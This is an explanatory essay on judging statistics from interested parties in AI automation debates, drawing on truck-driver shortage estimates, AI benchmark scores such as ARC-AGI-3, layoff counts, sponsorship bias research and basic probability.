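# How to weigh statistics from interested parties in debates over AI automation

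## Who supplies the numbers and why they are hard to judge

Debates over AI automation rely heavily on statistics, many of them from organisations that gain or lose by the answer. The American Trucking Associations' *Driver Shortage Update 2021* (2021) put the US shortage of truck drivers at just over 80,000. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. US employers blamed AI for 28 percent of the job cuts they announced in November 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), which takes the figure from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help the people they lay off.

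All three are hard to judge from outside. The trucking association does not publish its method. OpenAI chose which of several results for its own product to highlight. Only the employers could know why they cut those jobs, and some of them may not, since a company that loses customers and buys new software in the same year can't easily tell how much each contributed to the cuts.

### Who produces them, and what each gains

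An interested party is a person or organization that gains or loses money, influence or reputation depending on what a figure turns out to be. The term does not imply wrongdoing. Most of those who supply figures about AI automation are interested parties in this sense.

AI developers sell access to their models and raise money based on what the models can do, so test scores also serve as sales material. Vendors that sell a product for one particular job want buyers to expect savings and the public to expect no harm. Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), a one-page sheet from a driverless truck company, is aimed at truckers who wonder what will happen to their jobs. Trade associations lobby lawmakers for their member companies. The trucking association wants drivers under 21 to be allowed to haul loads across state lines, and a large driver shortage helps its case.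 Employers hold the payroll records and decide which reason to give for a layoff. Banks publish forecasts for clients who trade shares in the companies concerned, and may also earn fees from those companies. Consultancies that sell advice on adopting AI benefit if adoption looks urgent.

Unions and campaign groups have stakes too, which people who distrust industry figures sometimes forget. A union that wants limits on automation has a stronger case when the expected job losses look large. Campaign groups raise money on figures that support their cause, whether they warn about AI or fight its regulation. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, whose members include truck drivers and small firms that employ them, dismissed the idea of a long-term driver shortage before a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The National Academies' *Driver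 Retention and Turnover in Long-Distance Trucking* (2024) records this view. The association may well be right, but it also has a motive, because talk of a shortage leads to measures that bring in more drivers to compete with its members for loads.

Research bodies are harder to judge, since an institute's name can hide the interests of its backers. The American Transportation Research Institute, a non-profit group associated with the trucking association, has surveyed the industry about its biggest worries since 2005, and the driver shortage has made the top ten every time. The institute's ranking and the association's shortage estimates reflect the same interests, and the ranking only shows that haulage companies worry about a shortage, which they might do whether or not there is one. University-style papers can have interested authors too. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which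 compares how developers and outsiders test AI models, discloses that some of its coauthors had worked on models or evaluations that it examines. The team put every source through the same procedure, which is a reasonable safeguard but doesn't remove their stake.

### Which way a source would like the number to go

A source's direction of interest is whether it would like a number to be higher or lower, which can depend on the audience. Knowing it suggests which kind of error to look for. The trucking association would like the shortage to look big, so the errors to look for are those that exaggerate it.

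Developers' incentives are less simple because they change with the audience. OpenAI's announcement calls its model "the world's most intelligent and aligned", where "aligned" means roughly that the model does what people intend. The same passage reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Investors will like that score, and so will customers who want their software checked for security flaws. But a regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release could treat it as grounds for a restriction, so the company might prefer to show regulators a lower one. Readers who assume that developers always exaggerate will therefore misread a low score in a safety document, where the temptation is to understate. Torc is in a similar position. It would like truckers to believe that few jobs are at risk, and investors to believe that there is a lot of driving to automate.

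The direction of any bias is even harder to judge in the layoff count, because it depends on both the employers and the firm that adds up their announcements. An employer may blame AI for layoffs caused by weak sales, hoping to look modern to its shareholders, while another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of how its staff will react. The firm that compiles the count, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, sells services to companies that are cutting jobs, and the monthly count gets its name into the newspapers whether the total rises or falls. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the 71 percent jump from October to November in the headline. Three paragraphs in, she also gives the total for the year so far, 692,510, which is 41 percent lower than a year earlier. Including that figure suggests the firm was not trying only to cause alarm.

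### Why nobody can simply throw them out

Rejecting every figure from an interested party would often leave no data. For more than 25 years, the trucking association has surveyed haulage companies about driver turnover, the share of a firm's drivers who leave in a year. The National Academies committee found many faults with the survey. The association does not disclose how many companies respond or how many people they employ, so nobody can tell whom the sample represents. The committee used the survey anyway because it is "the only long-running data" on turnover in for-hire trucking.

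The committee then used the data to challenge the association's claim of a chronic driver shortage. In the survey, turnover averaged 92.7 percent at large long-distance carriers that haul full truckloads, and 11.8 percent among the long-distance drivers of carriers that combine many small shipments. The committee took the gap as a sign that the full-truckload business loses drivers because of how it competes and what it pays, and that its companies believe in a chronic shortage because they are constantly hiring replacements. If the committee had rejected the survey because of its source, it would have lost some of its best evidence against the association's claim.

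AI testing has a similar problem, because until a model is on sale, its developer is usually the only one who has it. Test results reported by the developer are called first-party results, and those reported by anyone else are third-party results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that outside evaluators need both access to a model and the developer's permission to assess its risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside assessment as voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, who frequently update their systems without letting outsiders reassess them. For questions about the most serious risks of the newest models, a first-party figure is therefore often the only one available.

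After release, the balance shifts toward third parties. Of the 248 post-release sources in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, 211 contain only third-party results and 17 only first-party ones. The other 20 come from developers who tested their own models alongside other companies', and the paper counts the other companies' scores as third-party. This fits the definition, which excludes only a developer's stake in its own model, but a company that publishes a rival's score next to its own still has an interest in the comparison. The California report uses "second-party" for contractors who evaluate a model on the developer's behalf, and reserves "independent" for people without commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

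### Two opposite mistakes

Readers can go wrong by taking a figure at face value or by dismissing it because of its source. ARC-AGI-3 has provided an example of each mistake within a few months.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organisation that built the test, confirms OpenAI's 99.9 percent but also reports 62.7 percent for the same model. The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses, the software around a model that determines, among other things, what it can remember from one move to the next. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. Comparing the 99.9 percent with a rival's score from the standard harness is therefore misleading, because the test conditions differ. The Next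 Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains this, but its headline goes too far, since the same model produced both scores. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the other to show how well a model does with its maker's own tools.

It would also have been a mistake to dismiss OpenAI's July 2026 complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark because it was self-serving, since it held up on the point about memory. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company complained, in effect, that the official harness had understated the ability of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI had chosen the new settings itself, but François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, replied that general-purpose settings are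 fair so long as every customer can use them and nobody developed them for this test. The Decoder, in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, interpreted his reply as a concession that ARC Prize's own score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

### Four questions to put to a figure

Both mistakes involve believing or disbelieving a figure as a whole. It works better to ask four separate questions: what somebody measured, how they measured it, who chose to publish the result, and what people are now using it to claim. The first three cover most of a figure's provenance (who produced it, from what data, by what method, and who paid). The fourth needs asking separately because people can use a sound figure in a bad argument.

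Statistics often measure something different from what their labels suggest. The trucking association defines the driver shortage as the gap between the drivers now in the market and "the optimal number of drivers based on freight demand", so the figure depends on someone's view of the optimal number and is not a count of vacancies. The Challenger figure covers cuts that employers announce, which may be years away. The companies in the November report include Procter & Gamble, which plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. A story from The Hill, carried by Inland News Today, reported the announced cuts as 75,321 jobs that employers "shed" over the month.

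Percentages also need a check on the denominator, the total that the count is a share of. Torc's sheet lists 7.6 million trucking-related jobs, 3.3 million truck drivers and about 400,000 long-haul drivers, and prints "5%" beside the long-haul drivers. That is their share of all trucking-related jobs, but they make up about 12 percent of truck drivers. Both percentages are right, and the smaller one suits a company that wants truckers to worry less.

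The method used to produce a number can change it greatly. GPT-6 Astra scored anywhere from 17.5 to 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness and how much reasoning effort the testers set. ARC Prize published the whole table, so readers can see which conditions produced which score. Readers cannot do the same for the driver shortage estimates, because the association uses proprietary techniques and does not publish its assumptions. The National Academies committee concluded that it could not evaluate the estimates directly. It did not find an error in them, and it had to build its case against the shortage from other evidence.

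It helps to ask who chose to publish a number, because that party could have chosen otherwise. OpenAI put 99.9 percent in the opening lines of its announcement, while ARC Prize, which had less at stake in either score, put both in the first line of its summary. A party can also choose to leave a number out. Trucking Dive gives the association's shortage estimates as 81,258 drivers for 2021, 78,000 for 2022 and 60,000 or fewer for 2023. At the association's conference the following year, its chief economist, Bob Costello, gave no exact figure for 2024. The omission may not mean much, since he also told the audience that the shortage had eased "for all the wrong reasons", by which he meant that there was less freight to move.

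Interested parties also reuse one another's figures. Torc's 2025 sheet cites the association's 2021 projection that the country might be 160,000 drivers short by 2030 as one reason automation will "augment and improve, not replace," the workforce. By then the association's estimate of the current gap had been shrinking for two years. Even if the projection is right, it isn't enough to support Torc's conclusion, because 160,000 openings would absorb fewer than half of the 400,000 long-haul drivers listed on the same sheet. Whether those drivers lose work depends mostly on how fast driverless trucks arrive, how many drivers retire first, and whether the local routes that Torc expects to open up pay as well as the long ones.

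## What a stake does to reported results

Torc would like truckers to worry less, and the trucking association would like the shortage to look large. These interests suggest which way each is likely to err, but not how far to discount their figures. Probability theory gives a fairly exact answer for a bare report, meaning one that outsiders can't check. Researchers in medicine, nutrition and economics have also measured how much results differ when the people who produce them have something to gain.

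### How far a report should move a reader

How much a report should change a reader's belief depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a company announces that its software saves customers money, and a reader starts out thinking this is 50 percent likely to be true. If the software works, the company would publish a favourable report 90 percent of the time. If it doesn't, the company would still publish one 60 percent of the time, because it can usually find a customer or a quarter that makes the product look good. Out of 100 working products and 100 useless ones, the reader would see 150 favourable reports, 90 of them true. The announcement should therefore raise the reader's belief from 50 percent to only 60 percent.

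Suppose instead that a neutral tester reports favourably on 80 percent of the working products and 10 percent of the useless ones. Eighty of its 90 favourable reports are right, so each one should raise a reader's belief that the product works to 89 percent. The tester is less likely than the company to announce that a working product works, but its favourable reports are stronger evidence because it rarely praises useless products.

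The company's likelihood ratio is 90 to 60, or 1.5, and the neutral tester's is 80 to 10, or 8. Multiplying any starting odds by the ratio gives the new odds. A sceptic who gives the software a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to 27 percent after the company's report or 67 percent after the neutral tester's.

Bad news from the company changes belief much more than its good news does. The company publishes an unfavourable report on 10 percent of the working products and 40 percent of the useless ones, so only 10 of its 50 unfavourable reports concern a product that works. An unfavourable report therefore lowers belief from 50 percent to 20 percent, three times as far as the favourable report raised it. Readers are right to give a statement against interest, a figure that harms the party publishing it, more weight than the same source's good news. However, an unfavourable report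 from the neutral tester would lower belief slightly further, to 18 percent. The company's bad news would be stronger evidence than the tester's only if the company published it less often about working products. If the rates were 2 percent for working products and 40 percent for useless ones, belief would fall below 5 percent.

Nobody knows these percentages for a real company. The exercise is still useful because readers can guess how often a source would have published the same figure if the claim were false, which is more specific than a vague worry about honesty.

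### Picking the best of ten

The company in the example can reach its 60 percent without making a false statement. It can do this by selective reporting, which means publishing only some of its results and choosing them by how they look.

Suppose a laboratory runs one model on the same test ten times. The scores vary by chance around a true average of 70, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 2 points. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, the best of the ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true average, or 73. The laboratory can then truthfully report a score of 73. A rival's model is better, with a true average of 72, but the rival runs the test once and publishes the result. The laboratory's best of ten will beat the rival's single run about two times in three.

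The average of all ten runs would usually have landed within a point of 70, so the laboratory had a good estimate and chose not to publish it. A reader who knew about the other nine runs could correct for them by subtracting 1.5 standard deviations. The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of runs, to about 2.5 standard deviations for the best of a hundred, so even a rough count helps. The same problem arises when a vendor chooses which customer to feature, a lobby chooses which year to start a graph from, or a developer chooses which benchmarks to announce.

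### How to read a missing figure

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that selective reporting should defeat itself. Suppose companies sell products that range in quality from 0 to 100. Each company has evidence of its product's quality, which it can show or withhold but can't fake, and buyers know this. At first, buyers might assume that a company that shows nothing is average, at 50. Every company above 50 then has a reason to show its evidence. Buyers notice that only companies below 50 are still withholding theirs and lower their estimate to 25, so every company above 25 shows its evidence too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing, and by then buyers know the quality of every product. Economists call this unravelling.

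If suspicious readers could force sources to disclose all their evidence in practice, a source's stake would hardly matter. Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) list two conditions for this: the company always has the information and the market knows that it does, and disclosure costs nothing.

The accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can hide bad evidence when the first condition fails. Suppose one company in four has no evidence because it never ran the test, and outsiders can't tell which companies those are. Then every company whose evidence puts its product below 33 stays silent. Half of the silent companies have no evidence, and their products average 50. The other half are hiding products that average about 17. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent company's product at 33, and a company with worse evidence than that would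 only hurt itself by publishing. Even if only one company in a hundred lacked evidence, every company below 9 could safely stay silent.

Outsiders usually can't tell why a figure about automation is missing. A vendor that publishes nothing about its customers' savings may have poor numbers or may never have collected any. When the trucking association's economist gave no exact shortage figure for 2024, his listeners couldn't tell whether the estimate was unwelcome or unfinished. A figure can also be missing for innocent reasons, such as the cost of a proper study or the wish to keep information from competitors, and many readers don't notice that it is missing.

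All of this assumes that companies can't fake their evidence. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled the opposite case in 1982, in which a speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener can check none of it. Listeners can still learn something, but less as the speaker's interests move away from theirs. In the standard example, the truth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the speaker would like listeners to guess 10 points too high. At best, listeners can learn whether the truth is above or below 30. A speaker who finds that the truth is exactly 30 would like them to guess 40. If they hear "low" they will guess 15, and if they hear "high" they will guess 65. Both guesses are 25 points away from 40, so the speaker has no reason to prefer either word. More precise messages would tempt the speaker to exaggerate, so listeners would stop believing them. If the speaker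 wants listeners to guess 25 or more points too high, listeners can learn nothing.

An employer's stated reason for a layoff is close to this kind of claim, since outsiders can rarely check it. A test score that anyone with access to the model can reproduce is closer to the evidence Grossman and Milgrom had in mind, even if its publisher has as much to gain as the employer.

### Sponsored studies in medicine

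Researchers have long studied sponsorship in medicine, because drug companies pay for many trials of their own products. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and four colleagues reviewed this research for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other backers.

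Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. If half of the independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies' overall conclusions were 1.34 times as likely to favour the product. Their conclusions also matched their results less often, so some of the slant seems to enter when people write up what they found.

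The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They could conclude almost nothing about side effects, because the interval from four papers ran from 0.64 to 2.93. Another 19 papers compared the size of the benefits, but in ways too different to combine. The review therefore measures how often sponsors get a favourable answer, not how much they exaggerate.

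It is also unclear how the slant arises. Lundh's team found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or chose which outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The team concluded that the standard checklists for bias can't explain the gap. A company may compare its drug with a weak rival, which may not show up on a checklist. Or it may pay mostly for trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case many of the favourable results are correct. Separating these explanations would require knowing which drugs work.

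For the same reason, studies of sponsorship can't supply a likelihood ratio directly, although some put limits on it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by non-profit bodies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Suppose that half of the companies' drugs were worth using. The companies' studies avoided an unfavourable conclusion 95 percent of the time, so they must have avoided one for at least 90 percent of the drugs that weren't worth using. Avoiding an unfavourable conclusion would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.1, and would raise a reader's confidence that a drug was worth using from 50 percent to no more than 53 percent. If nine in ten of the drugs were worth using, the ratio could be as high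 as 2, but the reader should then have been fairly confident before reading the study.

Partial sponsorship seems to matter as well. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials in which industry had a financial role. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of the exclusively industry-funded trials and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Both shares are probably higher than for ordinary trials, since researchers tend to cite successes.

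### Soft drinks and sweeteners

Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, examined 17 systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question by a stated procedure, so reviewers who search the same literature should reach similar conclusions. Two researchers classified the conclusions without knowing who had paid for each review, and a third recorded the reviewers' ties to food companies. One review reached separate conclusions for adults and children, making 18 in all. Ten of the 12 conclusions from reviewers without such ties linked the drinks to weight gain, while five of the six from reviewers with ties reported no clear link, mostly because the reviewers judged the evidence too weak or inconsistent.

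Reviews with industry ties were five times as likely to find no clear link, but the interval runs from 1.29 to 19.34 because there were so few reviews. If one review on each side had reached the opposite verdict, the ratio would have been 2.7. Timing doesn't explain the difference, since the six reviews with industry ties date from 2007 to 2011, and five of the six independent reviews from those years did find a link. Adjusting for publication year barely changed the ratio.

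The one exception among the six, a review with a declared tie to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, concluded that cutting down on drinks with calories may help people manage their weight. A body concerned with water has no obvious reason to defend soda, so the direction of a reviewer's interest seems to explain this exception better than whether the reviewer has any tie at all.

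The pattern is clearer in research on artificial sweeteners, because the sponsors compete with each other. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, examined 31 reviews of how artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. All four reviews with money from sweetener makers reached favourable conclusions, and all four with money from competing industries reached unfavourable ones.

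The other 23 reviews had no industry sponsor, and 15 of them also reached favourable conclusions. But authors without financial ties to the food industry wrote only one of all 19 favourable reviews, so authors with ties wrote at least 14 of those 15. A reader who checked only who had funded these reviews would have thought they were independent. Reading the disclosure statements would not always have helped, because authors failed to disclose their conflicts in 13 of the 31 reviews.

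Researchers who study sponsorship can have interests too. Seaman's *Industry-Funded Soda Studies Don't Recognize Obesity Risks*, a Reuters Health article, describes an analysis of 60 studies of sugary drinks, obesity and diabetes. Industry had paid for all 26 studies that found no link and for one of the 34 that found one. The drinks industry's trade association objected that the lead researcher had been a paid expert for the city of San Francisco. A better objection is that all 33 independent studies found a link. Chance alone should have given a few honest researchers a null result, so bias on the industry's side can't be the whole explanation. Either the independent researchers didn't publish some of their null results, or the analysis left some of them out.

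### Bias in a good cause

In 2010, Mark Cope and David Allison, obesity researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, named this possibility "white hat bias", after the heroes of old Western films. They defined it as distortion "in the service of what may be perceived as righteous ends".

Cope and Allison examined how later papers described two studies of soft drinks and weight, each with some statistically significant results and some that weren't. According to FoodNavigator's *Study claims obesity research is distorted* (2009), 165 papers had cited the first study and 41 the second. Cope and Allison's results, quoted by the economist Jayson Lusk in *Do Scientists Mislead?*, show that they judged 84.3 percent of the descriptions of the first study, and 66.7 percent of the descriptions of the second, to exaggerate the evidence against soft drinks. Only four papers understated the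 evidence from the first study, and none understated it from the second.

Those four papers make up 3.5 percent in Cope and Allison's count. Four is 3.5 percent of about 114, so the percentages must refer to a group smaller than 165, probably the papers that went into the weight results. The trade publication FoodNavigator also made an error, reporting that neither of the original studies had found a significant relationship with weight. Cope and Allison had chosen those studies because their results were mixed.

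Cope and Allison had received money from food and beverage companies, among many other donors, and Cope had just taken a job with a maker of soy ingredients. Allison said that his industry contacts had not prompted the research. Readers can check their claim that critics of soft drinks exaggerate, because they counted sentences in published papers that anyone can look up and judge again. If we had only their word for it, the claim would deserve a fairly low likelihood ratio.

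Later examples come from outside nutrition. Catalog of Bias' *White hat bias*, an entry in a reference work on errors in health research, describes an analysis of 437 articles that cited a major trial of remdesivir, an antiviral drug, for COVID-19. About 56 percent mentioned only the benefits and 6 percent only the harms. The entry notes that optimism or editors' priorities during the pandemic may also have contributed. Another example in the entry is a paper that linked vaping to heart attacks, although many of the heart attacks in its data happened years before the patients started vaping. The journal later retracted the paper.

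White hat bias is harder to detect than sponsorship because it needs no funding, so it seldom appears in disclosure statements, and the people who have it may not notice it. Someone who sincerely expects AI to ruin millions of workers, or to rescue the economy, can pass over an inconvenient result without noticing.

### Central banks judging their own policy

Economists who evaluate their employer's policies have a different kind of stake. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought bonds on a large scale to stimulate the economy, which is known as quantitative easing (QE). *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) collects 54 studies of QE's effects on output or inflation in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area, and compares those by central bank researchers with those by academics.

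Every central bank paper found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic papers. Central bank papers also reported larger effects and used more positive adjectives in their summaries. The gap was about the same when the team looked only at published papers, or gave more weight to frequently cited ones.

Career incentives may partly explain why central bank papers find larger effects of QE than academic papers do. Central bank authors whose estimates were one standard deviation higher later did better by about half a rank, or half the step from economist to senior economist. The leaders of Germany's Bundesbank were critical of QE, and papers with Bundesbank authors found smaller effects on output than academic papers did, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey, 38 percent said management always reviews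 papers before release. The team couldn't rule out a more innocent explanation, that people who believe in government intervention may be more likely to take jobs at central banks. Academics also have an incentive to find strong effects, because journals prefer them, and this would tend to narrow the gap.

Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, objected that the method lets a few extreme estimates strongly influence the average. When they used methods that limit this influence, they could no longer show that the two groups' estimates differed, though the difference in language remained. In a follow-up, Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) compared low, middling and high estimates separately. Central bank estimates of the peak effect on output were higher throughout, by 0.77 percentage points near the bottom of the range and 1.87 near the top, but most of these differences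 were not statistically significant.

The follow-up also argues that the extreme estimates deserve full weight because they come from respectable papers that central bankers have cited in speeches. Their influence is a good reason to worry if they are wrong, but it is not evidence that a typical central bank paper exaggerates. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that the highest estimates tend to come from central banks.

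Both teams had stakes. Weale had sat on the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates, and one of his studies often gives some of the highest estimates in Fabo's data. Three of the four researchers on Fabo's team work for central banks, so their main finding partly goes against their own interests, although a striking result also helps a researcher's reputation. These stakes don't determine how much influence a regression should give to extreme values.

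Applying the ratio of 1.27 from medicine, or 5 from nutrition, as a standard discount to figures about AI would be a mistake, because each field has its own rules about what a sponsor can choose. A stake can also affect how a figure was produced without making it inaccurate. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 score, for example, was accurate but came from the more favourable of two test conditions.

### Whether it is a fallacy to judge a claim by its source

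One objection to everything said so far about stakes is that it commits the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Torc's wish to reassure truckers, for example, has no effect on whether its percentages are correct.

The philosopher Douglas Walton accepts part of the objection in his book *One-Sided Arguments*. He holds that bias is normal in everyday argument and that finding it doesn't by itself show that an argument is bad. It becomes a fault when people expect a balanced exchange and get advocacy. A one-sided sales leaflet is acceptable, provided that nobody presents it as a neutral study. In the chapter *Detecting Bias* (2012), he treats bias as something to establish from evidence, such as a persistent pattern across a series of arguments, so a single convenient figure from a company would be weak grounds for accusing it of bias.

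Goldman considers a layperson who hears two experts disagree and can't follow the technical dispute. He distinguishes exoteric statements, which a layperson can check, from esoteric ones, which only specialists can. For esoteric statements, the layperson has to look for other evidence about whom to trust, and Goldman considers five kinds, including evidence of the experts' interests. If there is excellent evidence of bias in one expert, none in the other, and no other reason to prefer either, the layperson is justified in trusting the unbiased one more. An interested expert may lie, but an interest can also distort a sincere opinion. Goldman's example is a witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly, and who needs to give strong testimony to keep getting the work.

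The rule is of little use in debates about automation, where both sides often have something to gain. Goldman sees a worse difficulty when a whole field shares a bias, because other experts in the field will then confirm it, and he thinks an expert's past record may be the best guide. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) goes further, doubting that such attempts reliably leave laypeople with better justified judgements and proposing that philosophers give up the problem. That seems too pessimistic for a bare report. A report with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 still shifts a reader's estimate a little, and a reader who treats the ratio as 8 will make avoidable mistakes.

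The reply to the charge of fallacy is that a source's interest is evidence about its report, not about the thing reported. A reader who has only a company's word has to ask how often the company would have said the same thing if it were false. That question matters much less once the reader can inspect the argument or the data, because these are sound or unsound whoever produced them. For example, the study of sweetener reviews first reported that 4 of 9 reviews by authors without conflicts were favourable, compared with 18 of 22 by authors with conflicts, and said that authors with conflicts were 7.36 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Readers could calculate from those shares that the ratio was about 1.8. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020), in *Correction*, changed the 4 to a 1, which gives 7.36.

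But readers can inspect only what they are shown. Even a perfect record of the laboratory's best run leaves out the other nine, and reviewers using the standard checklists found nothing in the sponsored drug trials that would explain why those trials favoured their sponsors so often. The trucking association's turnover survey is a case in between. An unrepresentative sample might easily move either rate in the National Academies committee's comparison by several points, but it would be unlikely to create an 80-point gap.

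## The truck driver shortage and the economists who disputed it

The trucking association's estimates of the driver shortage are harder to check than its turnover survey, because nobody can count drivers who don't exist.

The American Trucking Associations (ATA) published its first report on a shortage in 1987 and, according to Transport Topics' *Is There a Truck Driver Shortage or Not?*, has estimated its size since 2005. The estimate was almost 51,000 drivers for 2017, a record of just over 81,000 for 2021, and about 60,000 for 2023. In 2019 the ATA predicted a shortage of 160,000 by 2028. *ATA: Driver Shortage Remains Near Record High* (Lockridge, 2022) reports that Bob Costello, the ATA's chief economist, told the association's 2022 conference that the shortage could pass 160,000 within a decade. The industry would also have to hire nearly 1.2 million drivers over the same decade to replace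 those who leave.

The 1.2 million figure sounds alarming because it adds up ten years of ordinary replacement, about 120,000 drivers a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the US government's employment figures, projected a need for 213,500 new heavy-truck drivers a year in the decade to 2026. It makes projections like this for every occupation and doesn't call the projected need a shortage.

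### How the ATA gets its figure

The ATA has described its method only in outline, but a study it commissioned in 2005 from the consultancy Global Insight gives much more detail. Burks, Kildegaard and colleagues (2023) pieced the method together from these documents in *When Is High Turnover Cheaper?* The ATA estimates how many drivers of heavy tractor-trailers current freight requires and projects that number forward using expected industry growth. It then projects the number of drivers from population forecasts by age and sex and the share of each group that drives trucks. The shortage is the difference between the number of drivers required and the number projected.

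Suppose a country has a million men in their fifties, of whom 4 percent drive trucks, and a million in their twenties, of whom 2 percent do. That makes 60,000 drivers. Ten years later it has 800,000 men in their fifties and 1.2 million in their twenties. If the percentages stay the same, it will have 56,000 drivers. If freight has grown by 10 percent, it will need 66,000, and the method will show a shortage of 10,000.

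The weakness is in the percentages, because the share of men in their twenties who drive trucks depends on how trucking pay compares with pay for the other work open to them. If higher pay raised that share from 2 percent to 2.8 percent, the shortage would nearly disappear. Higher pay would also make trucking more expensive, so some customers would ship less or use the railways, and the country would need fewer than 66,000 drivers.

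Global Insight's analysts forecast that the country would be 111,000 drivers short by 2014 "in the absence of substantial market adjustments". They noted that truckers' weekly earnings had fallen relative to those of construction workers, and that this would have to reverse for trucking to attract enough people. In 2014 fleets did complain of a shortage, and freight prices rose. But truckload pay also rose, people joined from groups that had supplied few drivers before, and carriers did well financially. By 2016 the market was sluggish. Because the market had adjusted, the forecast was not strictly wrong, but it was a poor guide to 2014.

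Costello has described the later forecasts in similar terms, as "a warning, a trend forecast, if things do not change". In *ATA's “Driver Shortage” Refuted By … ATA*, the OOIDA Foundation, the research arm of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), compares the forecasts in the ATA's 2015 report with the figures the ATA published later. The ATA forecast a shortage of 73,500 drivers for 2016 and later put it at 36,500. It forecast shortages of about 120,000 for 2018 and about 160,000 for 2023, and later put the shortage at about 60,000 in both years. It has also moved the date for a shortage of 160,000 from 2023 to 2028, and then to 2030.

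A forecast that assumes pay won't change can still help a fleet decide whether to raise pay. It is much weaker support for changing the law, because it leaves out the remedy employers already have.

### What economists mean by a shortage

In economics, a labor shortage exists when employers want more workers at the going wage than will work for it. David Blank and George Stigler gave this definition in 1957, in a study of whether the United States had too few engineers. Such shortages are common and usually end when employers raise pay. They can last longer if the law caps wages, or if training takes years, as it does for nurses. US law doesn't cap truckers' pay, and a full-time course for a tractor-trailer licence takes six or seven weeks. In 2022 a Minnesota community college charged $6,000 for one. A shortage of drivers should therefore last months, perhaps a year, not the four decades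 that the ATA's reports span.

A lasting shortage should show up in pay, since employers who can't find enough workers should raise wages faster than employers who can. Both Burks's team and the National Academies committee compared hourly earnings in long-distance truckload haulage, in which one customer's goods fill the trailer, with those in residential construction, which the 2005 study for the ATA had treated as a main alternative for truckers. Construction has paid more since about 2000, though the gap nearly closed for a short period around 2011 because house building had slumped.

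The comparison is imperfect because the truckload figures include office staff and executives. Nobody publishes hourly pay for long-distance truckload drivers alone. An earlier comparison supported the ATA more. Burks and Monaco (2018), in *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?*, a working paper that became an article in a BLS journal in 2019, found that from 2003 to 2017 heavy-truck drivers' earnings compared well with those of other blue-collar workers, and that their unemployment rate was lower. The two comparisons differ partly because truckers work very long hours, which raises their annual earnings more than their hourly pay. Burks and Monaco called the market "tight", and Burks's team later conceded that no clear line separates a tight market from a shortage. The pay data are evidence against a severe shortage lasting decades, but they don't rule out a mild one.

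The evidence on who becomes a driver weakens the ATA's case more, because it concerns the percentages that the ATA's method projects forward. Burks and Monaco used a government household survey to track people entering and leaving truck driving. People were more likely to enter the occupation and stay in it when it paid well compared with other jobs they could do. About 82 percent of drivers in for-hire trucking were still in the occupation a year later, which is normal for US workers. The National Academies committee also cites a 2022 study by Jonathan Phares and Andrew Balthrop, which found that truck drivers respond more to differences in pay than workers in comparable occupations do.

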